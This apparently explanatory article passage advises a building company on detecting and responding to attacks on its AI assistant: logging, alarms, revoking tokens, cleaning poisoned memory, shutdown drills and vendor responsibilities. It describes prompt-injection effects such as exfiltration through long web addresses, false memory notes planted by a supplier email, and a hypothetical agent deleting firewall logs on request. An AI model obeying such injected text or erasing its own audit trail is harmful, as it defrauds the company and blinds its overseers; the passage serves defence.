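Some attacks will get past every control, and the company can contain only those it notices. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include everything the model receives and writes, and its tool calls. The Australian Signals Directorate adds to this list what the agent retrieved, what it read from or wrote to memory, and any change to its identity or permissions. With these records, an investigator can find the email that preceded a strange payment.

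The agent should not be able to alter its own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. In one of its hypothetical examples, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Full logs are large and repetitive. They also contain copies of the confidential data the assistant has read, so they become another target. The building company could keep full logs for a few months and limit access to two or three people. It should keep a brief record of payments and memory changes for longer, since a false note may not cause harm until much later.

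### How each kind of attack shows itself

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attempt before it succeeds. If the assistant tries to open the payroll after losing access to it, someone should check what it read just before.

An attempt to sway a decision is the hardest to detect, because the assistant may not do anything unusual. The company can have ordinary software compare important facts in the assistant's answers with the official record. The software should raise an alarm if, for example, an answer gives a different account number from the supplier's record. The company can also check for documents that someone changed shortly before the assistant relied on them, and for notes that describe a company as trusted or approved. Staff also need an easy way to report a wrong answer, even one that looks like an ordinary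 mistake.

Data theft leaves more traces. The assistant may open records unrelated to the user's request, or produce a web address with a long string of text at the end. The marker data from the company's tests can stay in place as a trap. Nobody has a legitimate reason to look up a fictitious employee's salary, so if that salary appears in an answer or an outgoing message, it deserves investigation.

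An unauthorised action usually appears in the system where it took effect. For example, the accounting system will show a change to a supplier's details, which should match a clerk's request and a note of a phone call. A new administrator account also needs an explanation, as does a payment prepared at an hour when the assistant doesn't normally prepare payments.

The company should start with alarms that rarely go off by mistake. If the assistant makes 2,000 tool calls a day and an alarm wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will get 20 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them. An alarm for the invented salary might go off once a year.

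### Stopping the attack and revoking access

When the company suspects an attack, it should first stop the assistant from acting while preserving its logs. Turning off the chat window may leave the night account sorting invoices, so the company has to disable both. Someone then has to hold any payments the assistant has prepared and call the bank about those already sent.

The company should next revoke the assistant's tokens at each service that accepts them. To do this, it needs a list, made before any attack, of what each token opens and who can revoke it. After revoking the tokens, the company should try each one to confirm it no longer works, a check that would have exposed Cline's mistake. It should also replace any passwords or keys that appeared in text the assistant could read, since the attacker may have copied them.

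### Clearing poisoned memory

Revoking tokens does not remove false information from the assistant's memory. Suppose a supplier's email led the assistant to note that the supplier's invoices need no checking, and the company discovers this three months later. If it deletes only the note, the assistant may read the email again and write another. The company has to remove the email first, then delete the note and check where else the false statement may have spread, such as summaries that clerks saved in the finance folder.

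The safest way to clean the memory is to restore a copy from before March, but the company would lose three months of useful notes. If the assistant records the source and date of each note, the company can delete only the ones that came from the supplier's emails. It should also review the payments that relied on those notes. Brodt and colleagues argue for defences at every stage of an attack for similar reasons, since blocking the entry point does not undo what the attack has left behind.

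The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the operator can return to one that worked properly. Before switching the agent back on, the operator should repeat the attack that succeeded to check that it no longer works. The operator could then restore permissions one at a time, starting with those that can do the least harm.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

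Binance had stopped 57 attempts by North Korean attackers in 2026, according to Greig, but was not ready for the one that succeeded. It might have saved much of the money if it had not had to work out its revocation steps during the theft. Binance has since taken measures to respond faster, tightened its controls on devices and wallets, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and ways to block or shut down an agent quickly. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and it concerns agents that take harmful actions nobody told them to take. It explicitly treats actions caused by prompt injection as a separate matter. The advice still applies to prompt injection because responders need the same controls to stop an agent whatever the cause, which they may not know until days later.

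The building company could hold a drill late on a Friday afternoon. The owner tells whoever is on duty that the assistant has changed three suppliers' account numbers, then times how long it takes to stop new payments, cancel the tokens and reach someone at the bank. Staff should also practise paying a few suppliers without the assistant. If nobody remembers how to do that, they will hesitate to turn the assistant off in a real attack, when even a short delay may matter.

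### What falls to the vendor and what to the customer

The building company can't do all of this itself. The Australian Signals Directorate sorts its advice by whether it mainly concerns developers who build agents, vendors who supply them or operators who use them. These groups overlap, but for a company that buys its assistant, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Task | Vendor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
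| The model | Train it to resist injection and report test results | Test it with the company's own data and connectors |
| Permissions | Offer narrow permissions that expire | Grant only what each task needs |
| Exit channels | Fix unsafe links and maintain the approved list | Turn on restrictions and remove unneeded sites |
| Approval | Provide a reliable approval screen | Decide which actions need a person |
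| Logs | Record what the agent reads and does | Keep the logs and respond to alarms |
| Incidents | Provide a way to stop the agent and revoke its access | Rehearse using it and deal with the consequences |

Customers depend on vendors for several of these measures. In the Rogue Agent attack, for example, customers could not have found the overwritten file in Google's logs because the logs did not record it. A company should therefore ask about logs and shutdown before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another product. It should also make a named person responsible for the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, since it can be hard to trace which part of a system of agents caused a mistake.

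The US guidance is less complete. NIST asked industry and researchers how to secure agents, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and their remedies, with comments open until 18 December. The classification should help companies and vendors use the same terms, but the building company doesn't need to wait for the final version before it moves the payroll.

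### Flaws without a public record

When a company finds a flaw in software that customers install, it normally lists the flaw in the public catalogue of software flaws so that customers know to update. Some security researchers complain that AI vendors fix flaws in their online services without listing them. A vendor can argue that customers have nothing to install and that a detailed entry might help attackers find similar flaws. Some of these flaws do get listed, such as Microsoft's EchoLeak.

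Gavish describes an internal catalogue in which Google records newly discovered attacks, including those that outside researchers report. Google's staff reproduce each attack, assign someone to deal with it and use it to generate training data. This probably helps Google fix flaws faster, but an internal catalogue does not help customers check whether someone used a flaw against them before the fix. To check, customers need to know which feature was vulnerable and between which dates.

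A missing record also makes it harder to compare vendors, because a vendor that publishes every flaw may look less secure than one that publishes none. The building company can't change this practice by itself, but it can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to report any flaw that exposed the company's data, even if the vendor has already fixed it.
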